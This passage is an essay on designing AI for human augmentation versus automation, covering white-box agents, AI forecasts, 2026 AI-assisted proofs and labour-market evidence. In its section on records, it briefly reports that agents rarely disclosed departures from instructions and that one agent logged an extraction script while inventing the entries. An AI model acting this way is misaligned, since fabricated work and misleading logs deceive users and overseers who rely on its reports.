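One research problem for designers working under the augmentation framing is making agents fast enough for a conversation. A lawyer who asks whether clause 9 contradicts clause 14 can keep reading if the answer comes in two seconds. If it takes 20 minutes, she will turn to other work and come back to a finished answer, which amounts to delegating the question.

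Spoken requests allow less delay. *Speculative Interaction Agents*, by Hooper, Kang and colleagues, says that a voice exchange usually feels seamless only if the delay is under a second. It proposes that an agent should sometimes start using other software before it is certain it will need the result.

Quick answers tend to be worse. Researchers at the Stanford SALT Lab found that agents with a short, fixed thinking time kept up with events but decided poorly when the task was demanding, while agents with no limit on thinking time struggled under time pressure. Their system, AgileThinker, runs both kinds of thinking at once and passes partial results from the slower to the faster. The contract software could similarly give a provisional answer in two seconds and a better one a minute later. The designers would then have to make sure the lawyer noticed the correction, because she might already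 have acted on the first answer.

Shneiderman would object to the comparison with a conversation, since he insists that computers are not teammates or partners. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, reports that this dispute continues and holds that an AI system can be both a tool and a possible collaborator, provided that a person leads and has the final say. The disagreement affects what appears on the screen. A designer who thinks of the system as a tool will show the lawyer its settings and current state, while one who thinks of it as a colleague will give her a box to type in.

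### White-box agents

Unger and Narayanan's most ambitious proposal is for what they call white-box agents, which would show their sources, assumptions, methods, uncertainties and unfinished work in a form that users could understand and change. Developers usually judge an agent by its final output, and its intermediate steps may be hidden or so unlike a person's that seeing them would not help.

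In the contract example, an ordinary agent might advise replacing clause 14. A white-box agent would add that it had compared the clause with two of the company's earlier contracts, had assumed English law applied, and was unsure whether "losses" included lost profits. A lawyer who knew that German law applied could correct the assumption, and the agent could redo everything that depended on it.

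This would change what kind of oversight is possible. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) distinguishes between auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it as it happens, and steering it. A finished mark-up allows only an audit. To steer, the lawyer needs to see the assumption about English law early enough to redirect the work.

The main obstacle is a lack of data on how work is made. Unger and Narayanan point out that a model trained on a thousand Renaissance paintings, without the sketches and revisions behind them, might learn to produce a similar picture but could not guide someone through painting one. They call these missing records process traces. Coding models had many of these traces to learn from in programmers' public archives.

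Unger and Narayanan show why this matters by imagining a world without open-source software. Programmers write source code, which a compiler turns into instructions for the machine. A programmer who received only the compiled instructions could run them and see whether they worked, but she would find it very hard to locate a fault, keep the good parts or learn a technique from them. She could do little except accept the program or ask for another. Unger and Narayanan want to create the equivalent of code archives, and agents that work with those archives, in every field that lacks them.

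### What the records can be used for

A record of how a lawyer works can also help to replace her. Unger and Narayanan acknowledge a "quiet gold rush" for process traces, mostly for automation. They name Mercor, a company dedicated to gathering such traces, and accuse Meta of studying its own employees to replace them. Oderinwale explains the demand in *Automation’s Appetite for Human Traces*. Experts struggle to put what they know into words, and what they write down afterwards is incomplete, so the best place to collect their knowledge may be the software they work in.

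In a small example from Wang and colleagues, a record of how a person had done a task with scanned bills helped an agent do it alone. The agent copied the person's procedure, reading the bills one at a time, and got the answer right. The same record could have taught an assistant to show its steps to a bookkeeper.

White-box agents would probably add to the supply of records, because each correction the lawyer made would create another. Whether a company can use those records to train a replacement depends on who owns them and what the lawyer's contract allows, not on the interface. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson's proposal to give workers some rights over their expertise therefore matters to designers as well as economists.

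The steps on the screen also may not be the ones that produced the answer. Wang and colleagues found that agents rarely mentioned when they departed from their instructions. In its log, one agent described a script to extract data from five receipts, but it had invented the entries. Frontier models also increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning. An agent could give a lawyer a list of sources and assumptions that had little to do with how it reached its advice, and she might trust the advice more because of the list.

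Source code avoids much of this problem because the compiler builds the program from it. If the code contains a mistake, so does the program, whatever the agent wrote about it. Designers could do the same in other fields. The contract software could write a set of rules, such as "replace any clause that makes us liable for lost profits", and a simple program could apply them to the text. The lawyer could read the rules, change one and see which clauses were affected. She would still need to check that the list of rules was complete, and some legal judgments will not fit into rules. For those, she could at least read the original documents the agent cited.

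## What each framing led people to expect

The sooner software can work without a lawyer's corrections, the less reason companies have to keep building it around them. Supporters of both intelligence augmentation and artificial intelligence have been guessing since 1960 when machines will stop needing this kind of help. Their forecasts often combine a claim about what machines will be able to do with a claim about how soon employers will use them to replace people, and the second can be wrong even if the first is right.

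### Two forecasts from 1960

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI and later a Nobel laureate in economics, argued in 1960 and again in a 1965 book that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. He still expected people to keep their jobs, though people often quote him as if he had predicted mass unemployment. His reason was comparative advantage, the principle that workers should each do the tasks for which they give up the least other output.

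Suppose a machine can write 100 letters or repair 10 pumps in a day, and a person can write 5 letters or repair 4 pumps. In the time it takes to repair one pump, the machine could write 10 letters, but the person could write little more than one. As long as there are too few machines to do everything, the person should repair pumps. But comparative advantage guarantees only that the person has something useful to do. If machines are cheap to copy, the wage for doing it could be very low.

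By 1985 Simon's technical forecast had plainly failed. Most people still had jobs, as he expected, but that hardly tested his economics, because the machines he expected to compete with workers did not exist. In 1958 he and his colleague Allen Newell had also predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. The chess forecast came true about thirty years late. The theorem took even longer, unless one counts an open question in algebra that a program settled in 1996.

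Licklider's guess that the partnership between people and computers would last 15 years depended on much the same expectation. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much thinking of military significance by themselves before 1980. Licklider allowed five years to build the partnership, which left 15 to use it. So the leading advocate of augmentation and a leading advocate of thinking machines expected capable AI at about the same time, and both were much too early. Licklider's mistake made his programme look less important than it was, since people have worked with interactive computers for about sixty years. He added that the 15 years might be 10 or 500, but he gets little credit for this because so wide a range can't be proved wrong before 2465.

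### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that deep learning, the kind of machine learning he had helped develop, would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

Nine years later, American hospitals were competing for radiologists. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in 2025 that residency programmes had offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology that year, and that radiologists earned an average of $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. According to *The New York Times*, the Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than when Hinton spoke. It also had more than 250 AI models for them to use. US regulators had cleared over 700 AI tools for radiology, and 48% of respondents to a 2024 survey of European Society of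 Radiology members said they used AI.

Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and he thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This is a reasonable defence of his technical claim, since software can now match specialists on some narrow reading tasks. But it doesn't justify his advice, because an American who started medical school in the autumn of 2016 and went into radiology would typically have finished training in 2025, when radiologists were in short supply.

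Going from "software reads scans better" to "stop training radiologists" requires assuming that reading scans is most of the job and that hospitals will not order many more scans. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. If software took over all of that, a 56% increase in their other work would keep the same number of radiologists fully occupied.

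These figures are from 2024 and 2025, so they don't show that radiologists' jobs are safe from later software. They are also weak evidence for augmentation, because an ageing population needs more scans whether or not AI is used to read them.

### Jordan's forecast and the mathematics of 2026

In his 2018 essay, Jordan wrote that for the foreseeable future computers would not match people's ability to "reason abstractly about real-world situations". He concluded that solving the most pressing problems would take well-designed cooperation between people and computers. In mathematics, the forecast about abstract reasoning proved wrong within eight years. Jordan set no date, but if he meant "foreseeable" to exclude 2026, he predicted almost nothing.

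The first famous problem to go was one that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. He asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid, each point has four neighbours one step away, which gives about 2*n* pairs. If the unit is five steps instead, each point has 12 partners, because 3² + 4² = 5², and the total rises to about 6*n*. By choosing the unit carefully in ever larger grids, Erdős could beat any fixed multiple of *n*, but only just. He conjectured that nobody could do much better:

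largest number of pairs ≤ n^(1 + o(1))

The term o(1) stands for a quantity that shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had found arrangements in which the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount. The model used class field towers, a tool from algebraic number theory developed for quite different purposes. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) points out that it was a general-purpose reasoning model, not one designed for mathematics. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, one of nine who published a companion paper checking the argument, wrote that he would have recommended it to the field's most prestigious journal without hesitation. Noga Alon, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), called it an outstanding achievement, though he also saw reasons why AI might be better than people at finding such constructions.

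That left open whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis made that explanation harder to believe. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

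Alpöge wrote in a letter that he guided the work to the right setting, by analogy with a simpler case, and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). This fits Jordan's expectation that people and computers would work together, but contradicts his view of what computers could contribute. Nobody gave Claude the same problem without Alpöge, so it is impossible to tell how much his guidance added.

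Anthropic published another result on 2 December, and this time Claude found the argument itself. In a finite-dimensional complex space, every linear transformation maps some line into itself. For decades, mathematicians had wanted to know whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space also maps some smaller closed subspace, other than zero, into itself. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) recounts that Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced in 2013 that the answer was yes, then withdrew their proof after a gap came to light. Per Enflo posted another argument for yes in 2023. Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator that has no such subspace. The five-page paper builds on a construction that OpenAI published in October for an easier version of the problem.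 Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and worked with Claude on the writing.

Many others besides Jordan underestimated these systems. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Mowshowitz and Williams, 2026) collects several forecasts from the months before the Riemann proof.

| Who | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Terence Tao, mathematician | An AI-assisted proof might come in 2050 |
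| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, July 2026 | A proof in the 2040s |
| Users of Metaculus, just before the announcement | A proof in 2035 |
| "Superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records | A 10% chance that any further Millennium Prize problem would fall by the end of the year |
| Claude, asked about a 40-day window | A 0.05% chance |

Claude added that anything above 0.5% would be "badly miscalibrated". After the announcement, one betting market's odds that somebody would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% in about a week, which Mowshowitz considered an overreaction.

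### What "real-world situations" leaves open

Jordan's forecast was about reasoning on real-world situations. A mathematical problem is an unusual case because its statement contains everything that matters and a computer can check the answer. Williams suggests that AI models might be able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. A wedding planner has to find out things she isn't told, such as that two cousins no longer speak to each other, and a computer can't check her seating plan the way it checks a proof.

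Science is somewhere in between. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) argues that science suits machines because each problem is narrow and, unlike in business and politics, there is no opponent trying to deceive them. King led the work on Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose and ran experiments to test them, and revised them based on the results. Adam made new discoveries this way in 2009, nine years before Jordan's essay, so machines could already do some reasoning about real things in a small enough field.

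A group of scientists has set 2050 as the target for AI that can make discoveries worthy of a Nobel prize, and King considers progress ahead of schedule. His list of what people still do better carries weight because he is an enthusiast. It includes physical understanding, the unwritten practical knowledge of experiments, and recognising which questions are important and not just answerable. Margondai and colleagues add that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. Some of their other evidence for human superiority comes from tests in 2023 to 2025, and they acknowledge that AI has been closing such gaps on one benchmark after another.

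Reasoning about a situation that somebody has described is different from noticing what the description leaves out. If Jordan had told a current model about the British study, the old scanner and the new one, the model could probably have explained why the figure of 1 in 20 might be wrong. The geneticist's difficulty was that nobody had told her the pixels mattered. Claude made a similar mistake with its forecast. It later said its biggest error was failing to consider that somebody might be asking because the proof already existed.

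Jordan's forecast may therefore still hold where most of the work is finding the relevant facts. But it is becoming less accurate for jobs that a client can describe in writing, judging by the best agent's score of 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index. It would be risky to base a long-term argument for keeping people involved on the remaining cases.

### Whether Jordan's argument needed the forecast

Jordan based his case for a new kind of engineering on problems of provenance, incentives and uncertainty, which depend on the forecast to different degrees.

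Provenance hardly depends on reasoning ability. A brilliant reasoner who receives a risk figure without any record of the scanner behind it can suspect that something is wrong, but can't recover the missing record by thinking. Such records matter for the Riemann proof because no person has read all 17 million lines. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains why they trust it anyway. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same file. Two independent tools confirmed that the proof's theorem is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as experts had already written it in Lean's standard library. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. The communities ran these checks on an inert copy so that malicious code in the original could not interfere.

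The invariant subspace proof also required a check that the formal statement matched the question mathematicians had been asking. Anthropic acknowledges in its own files that no machine checks whether the statement in Lean matches the one in the paper, and a separate document lists small differences between them. Go Check Yourself traced the definitions back in *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) and confirmed that the formal version is about Hilbert spaces, not the more general Banach spaces for which mathematicians already knew the answer. Jordan wanted this sort of record-keeping for medical data. It becomes more valuable as machines improve, since people increasingly have to rely on results they can't follow. But machines can do a lot of the checking too, so the need for it doesn't by itself give people a permanent part in the work.

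The argument about incentives doesn't depend on the forecast either. In Jordan's market for road space, drivers need a reason to tell the system the truth, however good it is at mathematics. Machines may come to design such markets, since economists prove theorems about which rules reward honesty, and machines are now very good at proving theorems. People would still have to supply the preferences and decide what the market should achieve.

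Jordan's argument about uncertainty partly holds, because prediction-powered inference still needs real measurements, however intelligent the model is. But he also says that people judge better than language models how far to trust old or doubtful data. That is a claim about current machines and could go out of date, as his forecast did. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models mostly stated confidence of 80% to 100% whether or not they were right. Claude's estimate of 0.05% suggests that some overconfidence remained in late 2026, though the human forecasters also did badly on the same question.

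So if Jordan withdrew the forecast, he could keep most of his case for intelligent infrastructure, but his conclusion that people must do part of the reasoning because computers can't would be harder to defend. Anyone who still wants people to do part of the reasoning in intelligence augmentation needs another reason, such as Crane's view that human understanding is the purpose of the work.

### What people expect now

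The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has made the most detailed short-term predictions of autonomous AI. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described how superhuman AI might arrive in 2027. They considered that the single most likely year, although their median estimates were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress in the first year was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised that figure to about 75%.

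Their forecasts then moved earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only slight changes. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

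The forecasters' main evidence was METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic, described in 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined set of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It guessed that AI was by then responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which agrees with the forecasters' estimate that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such an acceleration by November below 4%.

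This is a serious reason to expect faster progress, but a weak basis for predicting a date. METR called the 80% a guess, and the public version of its report omits its evidence that growth in computing power wasn't the cause. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how difficult the tests are assumed to be. Most of the tests also have clear goals and checkable answers, as mathematics does, while a researcher has to decide which experiments are worth running. The forecasters' methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, and the forecasters admit they don't yet know why their previous model was wrong.

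The main forecast will have failed if 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher and without a substantial deliberate slowdown. Outsiders may find this hard to judge because it depends on a company's preferences, but a lab still competing to hire human researchers in 2028 would be good evidence against the forecast. The 35–65% forecast is harder to score because neither outcome would contradict it. Both forecasts are about capability, so companies could keep their office staff through 2028 without disproving either one.

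Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the best-known opposing view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. They expect the last step to take decades, as it did when factories replaced steam with electricity. Hinton's forecast about radiologists went wrong in the way they would expect. Narayanan's October 2026 agenda with Unger makes the most sense if people will be part of the work for years.

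The essay also makes claims about capability that could prove wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that many real-world thinking tasks are like chess, where machines far outperform people. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A forecasting tournament could settle the first prediction, and a clear AI win would count against it. Their claim about speed would be wrong if employers handed most office work to machines within a few years of the machines becoming able to do it.

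The proofs of 2026 don't refute this view, because a proof doesn't need a hospital to buy it or a regulator to approve it. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project. Both sides expected AI to get top marks on most existing benchmarks soon, and agreed that if companies built and deployed a strong form of AGI in the near future, it would not be a normal technology.

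## How AI is used at work, and whether assistants give way to agents

If machines will soon do whole jobs, people who use AI at work would probably already be handing over more of their tasks to it. Some supporters of autonomy expect this, for the reasons Gwern gave, and see an assistant as an agent that isn't good enough yet. JP Morgan's recruiters and Symrise's perfumers did help build software that later took over part of their work, but two companies are too few to establish a general pattern. Records of conversations with AI, payroll data and the products themselves allow a broader test.

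### What the Economic Index counts

Since February 2025, Anthropic has published the Economic Index, a series of reports on what people use its model Claude for. A classifier sorts sampled conversations into five types, which Anthropic groups under two labels.

| Type | What the user does | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Gives Claude a task and takes the result ("translate this document") | Automation |
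| Feedback loop | Gives Claude a task, then reacts to the result ("make it more casual") | Automation |
| Task iteration | Works through the task with Claude | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks for feedback on the user's own work | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks for an explanation | Augmentation |

The first report put augmentation at 57% and automation at 43%, according to HR Dive. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) gives slightly different figures for the start of the series and shows how the balance shifted in Anthropic's chat product.

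| Chat conversations | Augmentation | Automation | Directive type alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

According to PPC Land, augmentation rose slightly again in February 2026, to 53%. The August figures could support the view that augmentation is a passing stage, while November's could be cited against it. Anthropic thought new features, such as creating files and remembering earlier conversations, might have encouraged people to collaborate more. It still saw a slow trend towards automation, because automation's share was higher in November than in January.

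Companies can also connect their own software to Claude through an application programming interface (API), so that a program sends the requests instead of a person. By Anthropic's count, 77% of API use in August 2025 was automation, compared with about half of chat use. The difference is unsurprising, since an insurer that sends 10,000 claims through an API at night has no one there to discuss them. The chat figures alone therefore make AI use look more collaborative than it is.

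In *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) reported that automation had dropped sharply in the API data by February 2026. But Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had come to supply a large share of that traffic, and it splits each job into many small requests that the classifier labels separately. The drop may therefore reflect how agents divide up their work more than how much people delegate.

The growth of Claude Code could also make chat look more collaborative even if people delegate as much as before. Suppose that 40 of every 100 chats concern code, and users delegate the whole task in 30 of those and in 20 of the other 60, so automation is 50%. If half the coding moves to Claude Code, chat keeps 20 coding conversations, 15 of them delegated, and the same 60 others. Automation in chat falls to 35 of 80, or 44%. These numbers are invented, but coding did move from chat to Claude Code.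 This shift can't fully explain the November figures, because augmentation rose across many kinds of work.

Better evidence against the passing-stage view comes from long-standing users. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were less likely to give Claude a task and take the result, and more likely to work through it with Claude over several rounds. Their conversations also succeeded more often, by about four percentage points after Anthropic adjusted for the task, model, country and type of use. If people turned to delegation once they trusted the tool, these users should have delegated more. But people who found Claude disappointing had probably left by then, and early adopters may always have worked differently.

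### A style of conversation

The labels "automation" and "augmentation" describe how a conversation goes, which may have little to do with its effect on anyone's job. When a tourist has Claude translate a menu, the conversation counts as automation, though no translator has lost any work. A shopkeeper might spend an hour refining a logo with Claude instead of paying a designer, and that would count as augmentation. The count also gives a two-minute question the same weight as a session that replaces a week's work.

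In their work on employment, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors now write "complementary usage" instead of Anthropic's term, partly because "labour-augmenting" already has a narrower meaning in economics.

A small change in the labels can reverse the result. Jadhav and Danve (2026), in *The AI Skills Shift*, drew on the same Index and concluded that 78.7% of interactions were augmentation. They counted feedback loops as augmentation because a person refines the output, and feedback loops made up 32.5% of their total. Under Anthropic's rule, those would move to the other side:

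78.7% − 32.5% = 46.2% augmentation

Their choice has some basis, since a user who asks for a more casual email is exercising some judgment. But they present 78.7% as agreeing with Anthropic's original analysis, which found far fewer than four augmented conversations for every automated one. They also conclude that AI is overwhelmingly enhancing human work instead of replacing it, which a count of conversation styles can't establish. Requests to learn something made up 29.9% of their interactions, and many such requests in Anthropic's data come from students.

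Users' expectations for themselves don't follow the labels either. For its June report, Anthropic (2026) linked a survey of about 9,700 users to their conversations. Those who delegated most were the most optimistic about their pay, job security and chances of finding work. They were no less likely than others to say they were learning more with AI, though the developers METR studied showed how wrong people can be about what AI does for them. The sample also leans heavily towards programmers and managers, who may be better placed than clerks to keep the benefit of the time they save.

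When asked what they hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years, over half of the respondents described collaborating with AI on meaningful work or having careers that still mattered. Just over half also wanted AI to automate the tedious parts of their jobs. Many people evidently want both. Licklider similarly wanted to be rid of plotting graphs so that he could think.

### From suggestions to finished work

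The shift from assistants to agents is easier to see in products than in conversations, and coding tools have changed most. GitHub Copilot, released in 2021, suggested the next few lines of a program, and the programmer accepted or ignored each suggestion. Later, chatbots could write a whole function, which the programmer had to copy into her project, run and correct. An agent such as Claude Code reads the project's files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again when they fail, so the programmer can approve a finished change instead of each line.

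Anthropic reported in 2026 that on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, the share of projects with signs of a coding agent had more than doubled since late 2025. Although Claude Code can work by itself, people using it spent an average of 20 hours a week with it, which suggests that the agent had changed these programmers' work more than it had replaced them.

Anthropic's June report compared how much people delegate in different products by rating Claude's freedom to make decisions on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher than conversations in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more when doing the same kinds of task. For example, producing a blog post took a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but only one human prompt in Claude Code.

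Claude Code users chose Anthropic's strongest type of model far more often, but that doesn't fully explain the gap, because a difference of 0.26 points remained when Anthropic compared sessions that used the mid-range model, Sonnet. So a product's design may affect how much people delegate, even when the model is the same. Part of the gap may also come from the users, since someone who writes a blog post with a coding agent is probably used to delegating.

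Personal agents extend this beyond programming. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened its agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month, after launching them on more expensive plans in September. Fortune reported that Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects, and can do so without being asked.

Many people have access to these agents, but some may let them do much more than others. One subscriber might connect only a calendar and read every draft email before it goes out, while another might give the agent a credit card. Both would count as users of an agent, although the first still uses it much like an assistant. On the passing-stage view, the cautious subscriber will let the agent do more as it makes fewer mistakes.

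### Young workers in exposed jobs

If a company uses AI instead of hiring a junior analyst, payroll records are better at detecting the lost job than a survey of the company's AI users, which would not include the person who wasn't hired. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used data from ADP, which processes payroll for American employers. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month, and sorted occupations into fifths by how exposed their tasks were to language models.

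Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. If each group began with 100 workers, it would have ended with 89 and 110:

89 ÷ 110 = 0.81

Employment of young workers in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the other occupations. About half of that gap comes from growth in the other occupations, and most of the change came from employers hiring fewer young people, so the figure doesn't mean that 19% of these workers lost their jobs. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4%.

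Brynjolfsson and his co-authors also sorted occupations by the Economic Index's labels and found that the declines were mostly in jobs where people used Claude to automate tasks. Where use mostly complemented the worker, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced people. The labels therefore seem to carry some information about jobs, despite their faults. If augmentation is a passing stage, employment in the complementary occupations should eventually fall too, but it had not by June 2026. However, the main results rely on conversations from early 2025, before coding agents became common.

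It is unclear whether AI caused the decline. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, which could mean that something other than AI has hurt jobs for graduates, or that AI affects exactly the knowledge people learn at university. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) traces that difference mainly to education, health care and public administration.

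Earlier versions of the study emphasized estimates that adjusted for changes at each firm, which showed a decline of 13% and later 16%. The new version leads with the simpler comparison, and the adjusted estimates now depend more on the researchers' choices. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't explain why the gap is widening, because the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% under the simpler comparison alone.

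Some researchers doubt that language models started the decline. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) argues that it began earlier. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that some of the differences began earlier, particularly around the pandemic. They answer that by November 2022 the exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic relative position, so the later fall wasn't just a correction. It also continued long after interest rates, another possible cause, had peaked. These are good reasons to think AI plays some part, though they don't show how large a part.

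Studies of whole economies mostly find no clear effect from AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible link between AI and overall employment. Chandar, who co-wrote the payroll study, had found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations in an American household survey. In July 2026, when unemployment was 4.2%, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he and his colleagues "don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market" (Fortune, 2026).

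These results are compatible with the payroll study, which also found no widespread job losses. Workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations are a small part of the labour force, and a household survey may include too few of them to detect a change. The national figures are strong evidence that AI had not yet replaced workers in general, but they can't rule out that employers had started by hiring fewer people.

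### Vacancies and freelance work

*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reviews 2025 research which found that demand for labour fell and skill requirements became simpler in occupations prone to automation. In occupations prone to augmentation, demand rose and the work became more complex. Supporters of augmentation hope for this second result, since a job that requires more skill should also give the worker more bargaining power.

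Job advertisements are weaker evidence than payrolls because employers don't fill every job they advertise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI may encourage companies to post more vacancies with less intention of filling them. An employer may also advertise for complex skills without paying more for them.

Work has changed faster on freelance websites, because clients there hire for one task at a time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which writers' monthly earnings on one platform fell by 5.2% and writing jobs fell by 2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. In other research, demand for skills that AI could replace, such as writing and translation, dropped sharply, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%. Programmers gained from this new work, but there is no reason to suppose that many translators could do it.

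### A company with more agents than people

Anthropic has moved further towards agents than most employers, and it has studied the effect on its own staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's agents were logging six hours of interactive work for every hour worked by an employee. The company was producing more code per person, closing more sales per representative and processing more contracts. An hour of an agent's work isn't equal to an hour of a person's, so agents didn't necessarily do six-sevenths of the work.

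Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that agents spent 80% of the time in Claude sessions waiting for a person, so employees had become the slow part of the process. Gwern expected companies to remove the person in this situation.

The time agents spend waiting may be less wasteful than it sounds, because an employee who runs five agents and answers them one at a time leaves each idle for most of the day even if she never stops working. Anthropic's staff responded partly by building tools to keep track of their agents. The share of their sessions spent managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. Even non-technical employees would need about half the working week to read everything their agents wrote, so they can't be checking it all.

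A task can pass from assistance to automation while the people who did it stay on the team. Product designers at Anthropic used to write short pieces of text for the company's website, including the greetings on Claude's home page. In the spring of 2026, AI took over the writing, and the team moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude. Augmentation was a temporary stage for the greetings, but it led to different work for the designers, much as Raisch and Krakowski predicted when they argued that automating one task creates joint work around it.

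Junior staff did less well, falling from 21% to 14% of Anthropic's technical departments and from 27% to 9% of technical hires. Because the company is growing, these smaller shares don't necessarily mean fewer junior employees. At those percentages, a department that grew from 100 people to 200 would go from 21 juniors to 28. But vacancies for junior technical roles have also fallen sharply since December 2025. Anthropic's engineers have described a loss for juniors who are hired, too, because people now ask Claude the questions they used to ask colleagues. One engineer said that junior people came with questions less often.

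Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish a report that describes its product transforming a workplace. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) relays a Guardian article in which outside researchers questioned Anthropic's motives and the report's framing, when the company could have been weeks from listing on the stock market. Agents are also unusually easy to use at a company that makes AI and employs many programmers.

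In 66 interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude reported few layoffs but less hiring. According to 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, two-thirds of the companies had cut back on hiring because of AI, nine had reduced outsourcing, and only two had eliminated jobs and laid off the people in them.

Among uses of AI with a clear benefit, 55% increased the company's output, 19% cut its costs, and 7% directly benefited employees. Whether a tool augments a worker depends partly on who gets the time it saves. One executive found that staff were hiding how much time AI saved them. They wanted to spend the ten hours a week walking their dogs, and expected to lose those hours if they told anyone.

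### Companies that kept or brought back people

Some employers that automated work later decided they still needed people to do it. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in early 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people so that customers could always reach a person. Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 job cuts in July 2025 after introducing a voice bot, then reversed them the next month and admitted that it had misjudged whether it still needed the roles.

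Neither company gave up on automation. Klarna divided the work, keeping its assistant for routine enquiries and using people for the rest. Both cases show that managers can automate too early, but they involved the systems of 2024 and 2025, and a manager who moved too early in 2025 might be right to try again in 2027.

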